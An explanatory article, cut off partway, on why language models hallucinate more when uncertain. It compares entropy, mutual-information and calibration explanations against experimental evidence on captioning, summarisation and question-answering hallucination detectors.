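# Why language models hallucinate more when uncertain: the mutual-information and calibration explanations and their evidence

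## What do "hallucination", "uncertainty" and "mutual information" mean here?

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of a word) is to come next in a text. To write, it picks one token, adds it to the text and calculates again. Models trained on enough text write fluently on almost any subject, but they also produce statements that are false or that have no basis in the document they should be summarising. Researchers call this hallucination, and many of them connect it with uncertainty, because errors seem more common where the training and the input don't settle what should come next. They disagree about the reason. One explanation is that an uncertain model falls back on phrases that are common in its training text. Others point to the statistics of calibrated prediction, to tests that reward guessing, or to limits on how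 many facts a model can store. Much of the argument uses terms from information theory, and one term sometimes refers to quite different quantities.

### Prediction with and without a source

In many tasks the model receives a source along with its instructions: a news article, a table, an image, or passages from a search engine. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, write the probability of a text y, given a source x, as a chain of single-token predictions:

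p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the source x and on the preceding tokens. Removing x from every factor gives the language prior, the probability the same words would have without the source.

Suppose a summary of a company report begins with "Profits". The prior already gives "rose" and "fell" a higher probability than nearly any other word, because such sentences usually continue that way, but only the report shows which of the two is correct. A model that used only the prior would still write a plausible sentence, but it would often be wrong.

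### Faithfulness and factuality

In early work on text generation, "hallucination" meant text that departs from its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted any part of a summary as hallucinated if the input document did not support it. They did not count paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the document.

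One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article doesn't give the year of the election, but a summary from a fine-tuned GPT model placed it in 2016. The year was correct, and the human-written summary gave it too. The "2016" is factual, meaning true in the world, but unfaithful, meaning unsupported by the source. The same machine summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", a Conservative MP who does not exist, which is neither factual nor faithful. A summary that accurately repeats a mistake in its source is faithful but not factual.

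Whether a true addition is a fault is partly a matter of taste. Maynez and colleagues would accept one that improves a summary, and Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, agree that one could. The question made little practical difference in 2020, because more than 90% of the added material in the summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied was wrong. An experiment that counted unsupported words in such output was therefore mostly counting falsehoods. Unsupported words are less likely to be false when they come from models that have learned more facts. Even in 2020, the systems built on pretrained models had the highest share of additions that were true.

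The meaning of "hallucination" broadened once people began asking language models questions directly, often without a source text. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds. A model commits a factuality hallucination when, for example, it credits Thomas Edison with the telephone. It commits a faithfulness hallucination if it is given a passage placing the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region and then writes that the river rises in the mountain ranges of central Africa. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for plausible falsehoods, regardless of any source text.

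Researchers still do not agree on what "hallucination" means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would keep the term for confident errors and exclude answers such as "I am not sure but maybe". But they judge confidence by wording, and a model can state an answer as fact even when its probabilities were spread over a dozen alternatives. A definition that allows for all the rival explanations has to be broader: a hallucination is output that is not supported by its source or, where there is no source, by the facts.

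### Measuring uncertainty

The usual measure of how widely a model spreads its probability is the entropy of its next-token distribution, or predictive entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Suppose only three tokens are possible. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the terms are 0.020, 0.046 and 0.046, and the entropy is 0.11 nats. If it gives each token a probability of one third, the entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, which is the maximum for three tokens. Real vocabularies are far larger, and equal probabilities over 50,000 tokens give an entropy of 10.8 nats.

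The formula does not measure truth. A model gets the same 0.11 nats whether it puts a probability of 0.98 on the right date or the wrong one. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, Van Dijk (2026) makes this objection to methods that treat improbable text as suspect, arguing that a false statement can have a high probability because training favours fluent continuations.

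Uncertainty is harder to compute for a whole answer than for a single token. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model produces a new distribution at every step and has practically unlimited possible outputs (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of twenty tokens, which is too many to sum over. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) therefore estimates the entropy of an answer from a limited set of outputs. It also divides the estimate by the answer's length, because longer sequences tend to have higher entropy. This correction matters for any claim that long answers are more uncertain.

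### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A flat distribution can be harmless. Hundreds of words are acceptable after "For dinner we could have", and a model that has learned English perfectly should spread its probability among them. Only one answer is right after "The bridge opened in the year", so a flat distribution there is a sign that the model never learned it. The first kind of uncertainty is aleatoric, which remains because several continuations are acceptable or because the data are noisy. The second is epistemic, and more or better training data could remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) repeats an illustration from weather forecasting: a forecaster can be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% but be unsure of that estimate for lack of data.

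A single distribution does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. The standard way to find out is to train several models independently and see whether they agree. Many settings of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would fit the training data about equally well, and the trained models are a small sample of those settings. Xiao and Wang give an example with two imaginary groups of three models, each model assigning probabilities to three possible tokens. The entropies below are calculated from the probabilities in that example.

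| | Models that agree | Models that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 |
| Model 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 |
| Average prediction | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Entropy of the average prediction (total) | 1.10 nats | 1.10 nats |
| Average of the three entropies (aleatoric) | 1.10 nats | 0.11 nats |
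| Difference (epistemic) | 0 nats | 0.99 nats |

Anyone who saw only the average prediction could not tell the groups apart. In the right-hand column each model is nearly certain, and each is certain of something different, so almost all of the 1.10 nats is epistemic. The general formula is

H[p(y | x)] = E_w H[p(y | x, w)] + I(y; w | x)

where w stands for the weights and E_w for an average over the models. The last term is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. It measures how much the entropy would fall, on average, if one knew which weights were the right ones. Houlsby and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this term to choose which examples a learning system should ask about next, namely those on which plausible settings of the parameters disagree most. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep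 learning* (2026) lists the detection of unfamiliar inputs among its standard uses.

The split is less clean than the equation suggests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the mutual-information term only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that the estimate can be badly off. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites proofs that the term does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and tests in which estimates of epistemic uncertainty did little better than chance once the data contained real ambiguity. The term also can't detect an error that all the models share. If all three models put 0.98 on the same wrong token, the total is 0.11 nats and the epistemic part is zero, the same values they would have if the token were correct.

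### Calibration

Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are, and calibration concerns whether those probabilities are accurate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls a predictor calibrated when its probabilities can be interpreted as accurate confidences. Of the statements to which such a model assigns 80% probability, about 80% are true.

A calibrated predictor may still know very little. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days will be wet. For language models, Kalai and colleagues measure miscalibration using the set of strings to which a model gives more than a certain probability. They compare the set's total probability under the model with its total under the training distribution. A model that spreads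 its probability evenly over all plausible strings has zero miscalibration by this measure, though it has learned nothing about which strings are true.

Calibration is also separate from the ability to rank answers. Studies of hallucination detection often report AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random hallucinated output above a random sound one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A score can reach a perfect AUROC of 1 even if every probability attached to it is too high.

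### Three quantities called mutual information

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another: I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B). Papers on hallucination use different variables for A and B, so what mutual information measures differs between them.

| Mutual information between | A high value means | The question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| source and output | the model is using the source | whether uncertain models fall back on common text |
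| prediction and model weights | equally plausible models disagree, which is a warning | whether hallucination goes with uncertainty |
| weights and training facts | the model has memorised a great deal | whether limited memory produces confident errors |

The arguments from calibration and from grading can do without any of the three, since they compare probabilities with truth and scores with incentives.

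Researchers usually measure the link between source and output one token at a time, using pointwise mutual information (PMI). *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) computes PMI as a token's log probability with the source minus its log probability without it. The second term, the language prior, comes from a separate language model. Suppose the company report records a loss of income, and "fell" has a probability of 0.90 with the report and 0.40 without it. Its PMI is ln(0.90/0.40), or 0.81 nats. If the probability of "rose" is 0.05 with the report and 0.45 without it, its PMI is −2.20 nats. A token with a PMI near zero is about as likely with the source as without it.

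PMI measures how much the source text changes a token's probability, which is not quite the same as whether the text supports the token, so an unfaithful token can have a high PMI. For example, an article about Zac Goldsmith, Sadiq Khan and Boris Johnson's coming departure probably makes "2016" much more likely, although the article never mentions the year.

"Mutual information" refers to different quantities in two of the papers. For van der Poel and colleagues, it measures the link between source and output, and their paper's title presents it as a way to reduce hallucination. For Xiao and Wang, it measures disagreement among models, and they treat it as a sign of hallucination. They found in their ensemble experiments that epistemic uncertainty tracks hallucination better than aleatoric uncertainty does. Van der Poel and colleagues also measure uncertainty, but they use entropy, which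 they acknowledge mixes the epistemic and aleatoric kinds.

The third quantity measures what training has stored in a model's weights, before anyone supplies a source or asks a question. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, define a model's memory budget as the mutual information between its weights and the set of facts it should remember. They prove that under a tight budget the most efficient errors include confident ones. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how large such a budget can be by training small GPT-style models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn and so must be memorised. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate holds for larger models, one with a billion parameters could store about 450 megabytes. Guo and Li argue that less than the full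 capacity is available for arbitrary facts, because grammar and reasoning also take up space and do more to reduce the training loss.

Not everything in a model's weights helps it tell fact from invention. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the mutual information between model and data into rule learning, memory for atomic facts that no rule would yield, and excess memorisation, which is a record of which examples were in the training set. How to add two numbers is a rule, and a stranger's date of birth is an atomic fact. A trace of whether a particular true sentence appeared in training is excess memorisation, and it takes up room that could have stored a date of birth.

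## Do models hallucinate more often when they are uncertain?

On average, models hallucinate more when they are uncertain, but the strength of the link depends heavily on the task. Image-captioning models, and small chat models answering factual questions, make more errors when they spread their probability more widely. When a model works from a supplied document, most measures of uncertainty barely distinguish faithful answers from hallucinated ones, and some tend to give the faithful answers higher uncertainty. In the experiments below, a hallucination is output that the source does not support if the model is given an image, table or document, and a false answer if it is given only a question.

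### Why entropy and error can come apart

Xiao and Wang begin with a single prediction. Given the source and the words so far, some tokens in the vocabulary would state something false, and the rest would be suitable. If the model draws its next token at random from its own distribution, the probability of a hallucination is the total probability of the false tokens. The entropy divides along the same line:

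H = −Σ p ln p (over suitable tokens) − Σ p ln p (over false tokens)

Entropy can be high even when every likely token is acceptable. If a model splits its probability equally among a hundred acceptable words, the entropy is 4.6 nats and the chance of a hallucination is zero. The entropy contributed by false tokens is more closely related to error, but it does not always rise as error becomes more likely. One false token with probability p adds −p ln p to the entropy, an amount that grows until p reaches about 0.37 and then shrinks. A false token with probability 0.05 adds 0.15 nats, while one with probability 0.95 adds only 0.05 nats, although the model will almost certainly make the mistake.

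The equation therefore doesn't imply that more entropy always means more hallucination. It guarantees only that when the chance of a hallucination is close to zero, false tokens add almost nothing to the entropy. Beyond that, whether models hallucinate more when they are uncertain depends on how often false tokens hold a modest share of the probability and how often they hold most of it, which only experiments can determine.

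### Captions and table descriptions

Xiao and Wang trained four models to caption photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection of images with human-written captions. Three (FC, Att2In and BUTD) were recurrent networks, an older design, and one was a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The researchers recorded the entropy at each word that named an object and at each "-ing" verb. They then checked the objects against the pictures automatically, using a list of synonyms, and checked the verbs by hand in about 400 captions per model. The table gives the percentage of verbs that did not suit the picture.

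| Entropy at the verb | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8–1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 1.6–2.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| 2.4–3.2 | 12.9 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| 3.2–4.0 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| above 4.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 25.5 | 43.8 |

Objects followed the same pattern in all four models. The trend is clear, but the bottom row may depend on very few words. The transformer's 43.75% could come from as few as 7 wrong verbs out of 16. Most verbs in that row were still right. The risk at a given entropy also varies by model. The transformer had the highest error rate at high entropy, although it hallucinated the least overall.

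Some captions show where the uncertainty came from. At the word "cake", the BUTD model had an entropy of 0.09 for a couple cutting their wedding cake, and 5.29 for a woman with a cup, where candles in the background looked like cakes. But it also had an entropy of 4.80 at "motorcycle" for a photograph that really did show a motorcycle, covered in vines. (The researchers picked these examples by hand.)

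They also used ensembles to split the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Across the four models, epistemic uncertainty correlated with hallucination at between 0.27 and 0.36, and aleatoric uncertainty at between 0.13 and 0.30. The epistemic correlation was higher for every model, though only slightly for FC (0.313 against 0.299). All of these correlations are weak. At the largest, a straight-line prediction from epistemic uncertainty would account for about 13% of the variation in whether a word was hallucinated (0.36 squared).

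Another experiment used ToTTo, a collection of Wikipedia tables, each with highlighted cells and a sentence describing them. The researchers trained a recurrent network to write the sentences and ranked its output by average entropy per token. People then judged samples from the bottom, middle and top 5% of the ranking.

| Average entropy | Faithful to the table | Fluent | Covers more than the human-written sentence |
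|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04–0.27 | 99.0% | 100.0% | 7.7% |
| 0.83–0.89 | 78.9% | 87.3% | 16.9% |
| 1.83–3.74 | 41.3% | 46.0% | 4.7% |

These numbers are the most striking in the 2021 paper, but they are weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons. They come from the extremes of a ranking, which exaggerates the difference between ordinary cases. And more than half of the high-entropy sentences were not fluent, unlike the fluent, plausible falsehoods that readers worry about in newer models. Sentences in the middle group were the most likely to cover more than the reference, perhaps because the human writers had included some table facts only some of the time. A model trained on their sentences would be unsure whether to mention such a fact, even if it had the fact right.

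### Forty-six scores on four tasks

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, ran a much broader test. They computed 46 uncertainty scores for answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct and from the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. There were four tasks, with roughly 2,000 answers per model in each:

- RAGTruth tests faithfulness. The models summarise articles, answer questions from passages or describe structured data, and human annotators mark whatever the source contradicts or fails to support. One marked span is enough for an answer to count as hallucinated.
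- PreciseWikiQA consists of short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, which the models answer without a source.
- LongWiki asks for long answers. A larger language model checks each claim against Wikipedia, and an answer counts as an error if it scores below 0.5 on a measure that combines the share of supported claims with their number.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that do not exist. A model makes an error if it accepts the premise.

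The table shows the AUROC of some of the scores, averaged over the three models. A value below 0.5 means the hallucinated answers tended to get lower uncertainty scores.

| Score | Faithfulness | Short questions | Long answers | Non-existent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Average token entropy | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
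| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Average PMI | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Conditional PMI | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Answer length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Sequence probability counts an answer as uncertain if the model gave the whole string of tokens a low probability. Claim-conditioned probability uses the ten most likely tokens at each position. It counts only the alternatives that would contradict the most likely token, so a choice between synonyms does not add to the measured uncertainty.

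On short questions, most uncertainty scores helped distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. The best had an average AUROC of 0.75, and one that measures agreement among sampled answers reached 0.81 on Mistral. However, between 86% and 93% of the three models' evaluated answers were wrong, so AUROC here mostly reflects whether the models were unusually certain about the few answers they got right.

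Averaged across models, token entropy and many of the other scores were no better than chance at detecting unfaithful text, but results varied widely between models. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.76 on Mistral, 0.63 on the larger Llama and 0.53 on the smaller one. Uncertainty can therefore sometimes reveal unfaithful text, though a score that works on one model may be useless on another. Part of the difficulty is the task itself, since even AlignScore, a separate model trained to check whether one text supports another, averaged only 0.71 with a reference text to compare against.

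For each model, the best available uncertainty score was better at detecting answers that contradicted the source than answers that added unsupported information. The figures were 0.75 for contradictions and 0.67 for additions on the larger Llama, and 0.68 and 0.58 on the smaller one. Unsupported additions, which the scores detected less well, are the errors one would expect from a model that falls back on common phrases.

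RAGTruth's design puts some scores at a disadvantage. Its annotators labeled a fixed set of answers, so Agnimo and colleagues could not generate new ones. Instead, they ran each model over its old answers to recover the token probabilities. Sampling-based scores used ten new answers to the same prompt, so they measured how much the model's answers to that prompt varied, while the label applied to an earlier answer. This may partly explain why semantic entropy scored as low as 0.32 on Mistral.

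A score's success on one task did not carry over to another. For a given model, the rankings of the scores on different tasks had an agreement of 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relation. For a given task, the rankings agreed more closely across models, at 0.66 for short questions, 0.71 for long answers and about 0.3 for the other two tasks.

Scores built on PMI were among the worst. If a model hallucinates because it ignores its source, the hallucinated words should have a low PMI, so Agnimo and colleagues counted a low average PMI as high uncertainty. On RAGTruth this score had an AUROC of 0.33, meaning that in about two-thirds of random pairs of one hallucinated and one non-hallucinated answer, the hallucinated answer had the higher PMI. This is some evidence against the idea that hallucinations come from ignoring the source, but it is not a direct test. Agnimo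 and colleagues computed the unconditional probabilities without any prompt, so the score also reflects the effect of the instructions. The answers also averaged about 194 tokens, and averaging over that many can easily hide the effect of a few unsupported words.

Conditional PMI, which corrects for the language prior only where entropy is high, comes from the method that van der Poel and colleagues designed for choosing the next word of a summary. The formula probably explains much of its AUROC of 0.31 on short questions. Wherever the entropy is above 0.0656 nats, the score adds 3.6 times the token's log probability without the prompt, which is a negative number. If a model is uncertain about a token and gives it a probability of 0.20 with the prompt and 0.01 without it, that token contributes −ln 0.20 + 3.6 ln 0.01, or about −15. A token the model is nearly certain of contributes about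 0. Uncertainty about a token therefore lowers the score, which is supposed to rise with uncertainty. The formula makes sense for comparing candidate words at one position, where the entropy is the same for all of them, but not for comparing whole answers.

### Answer length as a rival explanation

The simplest measure in the test was the number of tokens in the answer. On RAGTruth, length alone had an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama-2-13B, better than any uncertainty score for that model (the best, which uses attention weights, had 0.69). The share of that model's answers containing a hallucination was 27% in the shortest fifth and 85% in the longest. An answer counts as hallucinated if it has even one unsupported span, so a longer answer has more chances to be counted.

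Length also gets into the uncertainty scores themselves. Sequence probability adds up the negative log probability of every token, so it grows with each word even if the model stays equally sure throughout. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 50 tokens scores 5.3 nats and an answer of 200 tokens scores 21.1. Log perplexity is the same total divided by the number of tokens. Agnimo and colleagues tested both versions on RAGTruth:

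| Model | Length | Sequence probability | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Dividing by length removed most of the signal on Mistral and reversed the ranking on both Llama models. On Llama-2-13B, the hallucinated answer in a random pair usually had the higher average probability per token.

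A fairer check compares answers of similar length. When the researchers split the answers into five length groups, sequence probability was still predictive in every group on Mistral, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75. On both Llama models, it fell to about chance or lower. Length therefore seems to explain the apparent link on the Llama models but not on Mistral. Within the groups, token count was barely predictive (an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57), as expected if the grouping had removed most of the variation in length.

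Length failed as a predictor on LongWiki because more than 99% of the larger Llama's answers reached the 256-token limit, so their length hardly varied. On the questions about non-existent things, length was a very strong predictor for the same model, at 0.87, presumably because declining takes fewer words than describing something imaginary. Log perplexity scored 0.25 on that task, which means the model usually gave its invented answers higher per-token probabilities than its refusals.

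Similar problems affect older comparisons between uncertainty scores. According to Agnimo and colleagues, Santilli and colleagues showed in 2025 that answer length can bias both the uncertainty score and the automatic measure of correctness. When it biases both, counting tokens can rival much more elaborate methods. Ielanskyi and colleagues found the same year that changing the measure of correctness can substantially change which method performs best. Bakman and colleagues tested nineteen methods under more realistic conditions and found that most were sensitive to the choice of threshold and vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

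### Not knowing, or having several good answers

Even an uncertainty score free of length effects can wrongly suggest that a model doesn't know the answer. A model may spread its probability over many outputs because it doesn't know the answer, because one answer has many wordings, or because many answers are right.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with the wordings. The program samples several answers to the same question, ten in the tests by Agnimo and colleagues. A second model then compares them in pairs, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, divided by the total for all the samples. The score is the entropy over the groups:

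H = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

where C runs over the groups. Suppose ten equally probable answers give the year a bridge opened. If all ten give 1932 in different words, there is one group and the semantic entropy is zero, although the entropy over the ten wordings would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If five answers give 1932, three give 1934 and two give 1936, the semantic entropy is 1.03 nats.

A simpler score, which only counts the groups, did better on short questions, with an average AUROC of 0.73 against 0.68 for semantic entropy. Most of the gap came from Llama-2-13B, where semantic entropy fell to 0.59, possibly because it weights each sample by the probability of its whole text. That probability shrinks with every extra token, so one short answer can outweigh several longer ones. The result also depends on the model that groups the answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations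 in LLMs* (2026) reports better detection with a variant of semantic entropy that accounts for uncertainty in the sequence probabilities, but warns that the grouping model's mistakes can carry over into the score. Its tests, too, covered only relatively small models.

Semantic entropy can be high even when a model knows the subject, because a question may have several right answers. A model that knows dozens of cities in Texas, for example, will produce dozens of answers with different meanings when asked to name one, which gives a high score. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test for such cases, called iterative prompting. The program asks the model a question, then asks again with the first answer included in the prompt as one possible answer. If the model knows the subject, the first answer should not much affect the second,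 but if it doesn't, it is likely to repeat the first answer.

The reasoning behind the method is mathematical. Multiplying the probability of the first answer by that of the second, given the first, yields a joint distribution over pairs of answers:

p(y₁, y₂ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁)

The researchers assume that the answers are independent in the true distribution, because giving one answer does not change which answers are right. Any dependence in the model's distribution is then an error. The mutual information between the two answers measures that dependence. It is also the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between the model's joint distribution and any distribution with independent answers. Since the true distribution is one of these, the mutual information is a lower bound on the model's divergence from it. In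 this fourth use of the term, a high mutual information means that the model is far from the truth.

The following example has two possible answers, A and B.

| | Both answers are right | The model does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A and B at first | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Probability of repeating the answer in the prompt | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Entropy of the first answer | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
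| Mutual information between the answers | 0 nats | 0.37 nats |

The entropy is the same in both columns, so only the mutual information distinguishes them. But the method depends on how the model responds to suggested answers. A model that repeats any answer suggested in its prompt will appear uncertain even about questions it otherwise answers correctly. If a model responds to "a possible answer is Houston" by naming a different city, its answers will also depend on the suggestion, even if it has learned that both cities are correct. The method also can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time, because the mutual information is then zero.

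Neither Agnimo and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested iterative prompting, so we don't yet know how it compares with the other scores. In the tests mentioned earlier, estimates of epistemic uncertainty did little better than chance on ambiguous data. This is discouraging, because iterative prompting is meant to handle ambiguity.

### Tests on newer models

Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 2 date from 2023 and are far weaker than current systems. Agnimo and colleagues used them because RAGTruth has human annotations for their answers, and because they are small and their open weights give access to token probabilities. Better models make fewer errors and may make different ones.

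Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two newer but still small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, two sets of factual questions with short answers. The researchers first rephrased each question many times and varied the instructions, then sorted the model's wrong original answers into three groups: errors that disappeared under at least one rewording, errors that persisted under all of them, and cases in which the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once.

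When all the instructions required an answer, persistent errors made up 36% of the cases and admissions of uncertainty 2%. When one instruction invited the model to say "I don't know", persistent errors fell to 4% and admissions rose to 32%. So most of the persistent errors occurred where the model was uncertain and could say so, which supports the link between uncertainty and hallucination in these newer models.

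The seven uncertainty-based detectors were much less successful with the remaining errors. They gave their highest average scores to cases where the model had expressed uncertainty, and they missed 50.4% of the remaining persistent errors, although results varied widely between detectors. Declining to answer when uncertain creates a selection effect, because it removes a model's uncertain errors from the count and leaves those made with high certainty. If models become better at declining, the correlation between uncertainty and error should weaken among the answers they give, even if nothing else about them changes.

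When larger models write out their reasoning, it is also unclear where in the text the uncertainty lies. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) took ten written solutions to each problem from models including GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. The problems covered mathematics, graduate-level science, causal reasoning and tracking objects as they change places. Most of the detectors compared the ten solutions with one another, and one was a normalised form of semantic entropy.

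The researchers then edited the solutions. In one version they replaced every final answer with the correct one, and in another they deleted the lines that announced the answer. The reasoning was unchanged, so a detector that measured doubt in the reasoning should have worked about as well as before. The performance of several detectors changed a great deal, because much of their apparent skill had come from cues in the final answers, such as whether the ten samples agreed on a number. The most stable detector, built by Zollicoffer and colleagues, used simple features of the text: whether hedging words become more frequent, how the length of the steps changes, and how much vocabulary the ten solutions share. Uncertainty and error do seem to be connected in these larger models, but a detector can pick up the connection without assessing the reasoning.

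### Correlation and cause

A correlation between uncertainty and hallucination does not show that uncertainty causes hallucination, because something else may cause both. A blurred photograph makes the right word harder to predict and a wrong word more likely, and a fact that is rare in the training data can do the same. Forcing the model's entropy down would not give it any more information about what is in the photograph.

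The correlation also doesn't favour one explanation over most of its rivals. Errors will cluster where entropy is high if uncertain models fall back on common text, if a calibrated model has to spread its probability over facts it never learned, or if a model guesses because tests reward guessing. The limited-memory explanation differs somewhat because it also predicts confident errors. A reliable correlation is enough for practical purposes, such as choosing which answers a person should check. To explain the correlation, researchers need an experiment that changes the model's uncertainty, or its response to that uncertainty, while keeping the source and the task the same.

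Xiao and Wang tried something close to that. Captioning programs usually choose their words by beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial sentences, extends each by one token and again keeps the best. The usual ranking is by log probability. Xiao and Wang subtracted a penalty for uncertainty:

score = log p(y | x) − λ u(y | x)

u is the uncertainty accumulated over the sentence y, and λ is the weight of the penalty. They tried epistemic, aleatoric and total uncertainty as u, each estimated from ensembles of five models. The table shows results for the BUTD model. A generic caption is one like "there is no image here to provide a caption for".

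| Penalty | λ | Hallucinated objects | Objects mentioned | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.5% | 7,328 | 0% |
| Epistemic | 20 | 4.9% | 7,078 | 0.2% |
| Epistemic | 80 | 3.6% | 6,493 | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric | 1.0 | 4.7% | 6,800 | 1.0% |
| Aleatoric | 4.0 | 4.1% | 4,349 | 28.4% |

Penalising epistemic uncertainty worked better, as the correlations suggested. At the same level of hallucination, the captions were closer to the human ones and rarely omitted a description of the picture. In one case, a moderate penalty led the model to drop a table that was not in the photograph and to add, correctly, that the flowers in a vase were white.

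Much of the improvement came from mentioning fewer objects, however. If the percentages are shares of the objects mentioned, the strongest epistemic penalty removed about 170 hallucinated objects and about 670 real ones. The penalty also didn't change each model's probabilities, only which sentence the search selected. The experiment therefore shows that avoiding words the model is uncertain about can prevent some hallucinations, but not that the uncertainty caused them.

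The gain was smaller still for table descriptions. People judged 79% of ToTTo sentences faithful without a penalty, 84% with an epistemic penalty of 10, and 80% with a penalty of 20. Each figure comes from 100 sentences, so a difference of five points could easily be chance. Fluency fell from 92% to 83% and then to 73% as the penalty rose. At the highest penalty, the model left the Olympics out of a sentence about an athlete's score at the 2008 Summer Olympics, although the table supported that detail.

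## Does an uncertain model fall back on common text?

A summarising model's language prior is the set of probabilities it would give to the next word without the article. Van der Poel and colleagues suggest that when a model is uncertain what should come next, it hallucinates because it defaults to words that are likely regardless of the article. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because it measured uncertainty but not whether models shifted towards common text. Later experiments by other groups show that models do have default outputs when they lack knowledge, though these are often not the most common text in their training data. In the summarisation experiments below, a hallucination is output that the source does not support, while in the question-answering experiments, which have no source, it is a false answer.

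### Bland replies in dialogue

The idea comes from early chatbots. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a recurrent network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. The network ranked "I don't know" first in reply to "What is your name?", well above "My name is Robert", and also ranked it first for "How old are you?" and "What are you doing?". About 0.45% of the subtitle sentences contained "I don't know", a high rate for such varied text, while any particular informative reply was rare.

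Li and colleagues blamed the way such programs choose a reply. The usual method looks for the reply T with the highest probability given the message S, and a phrase that suits almost any message does well by that standard. They subtracted a multiple of the reply's log probability without the message:

score = log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

With λ = 1, this is the pointwise mutual information between message and reply. By Bayes' theorem it also equals log p(S | T) − log p(S), so a reply scores higher when the message is easier to guess from it. The question is easy to guess from "My name is Robert" but not from "I don't know", which could answer almost any question.

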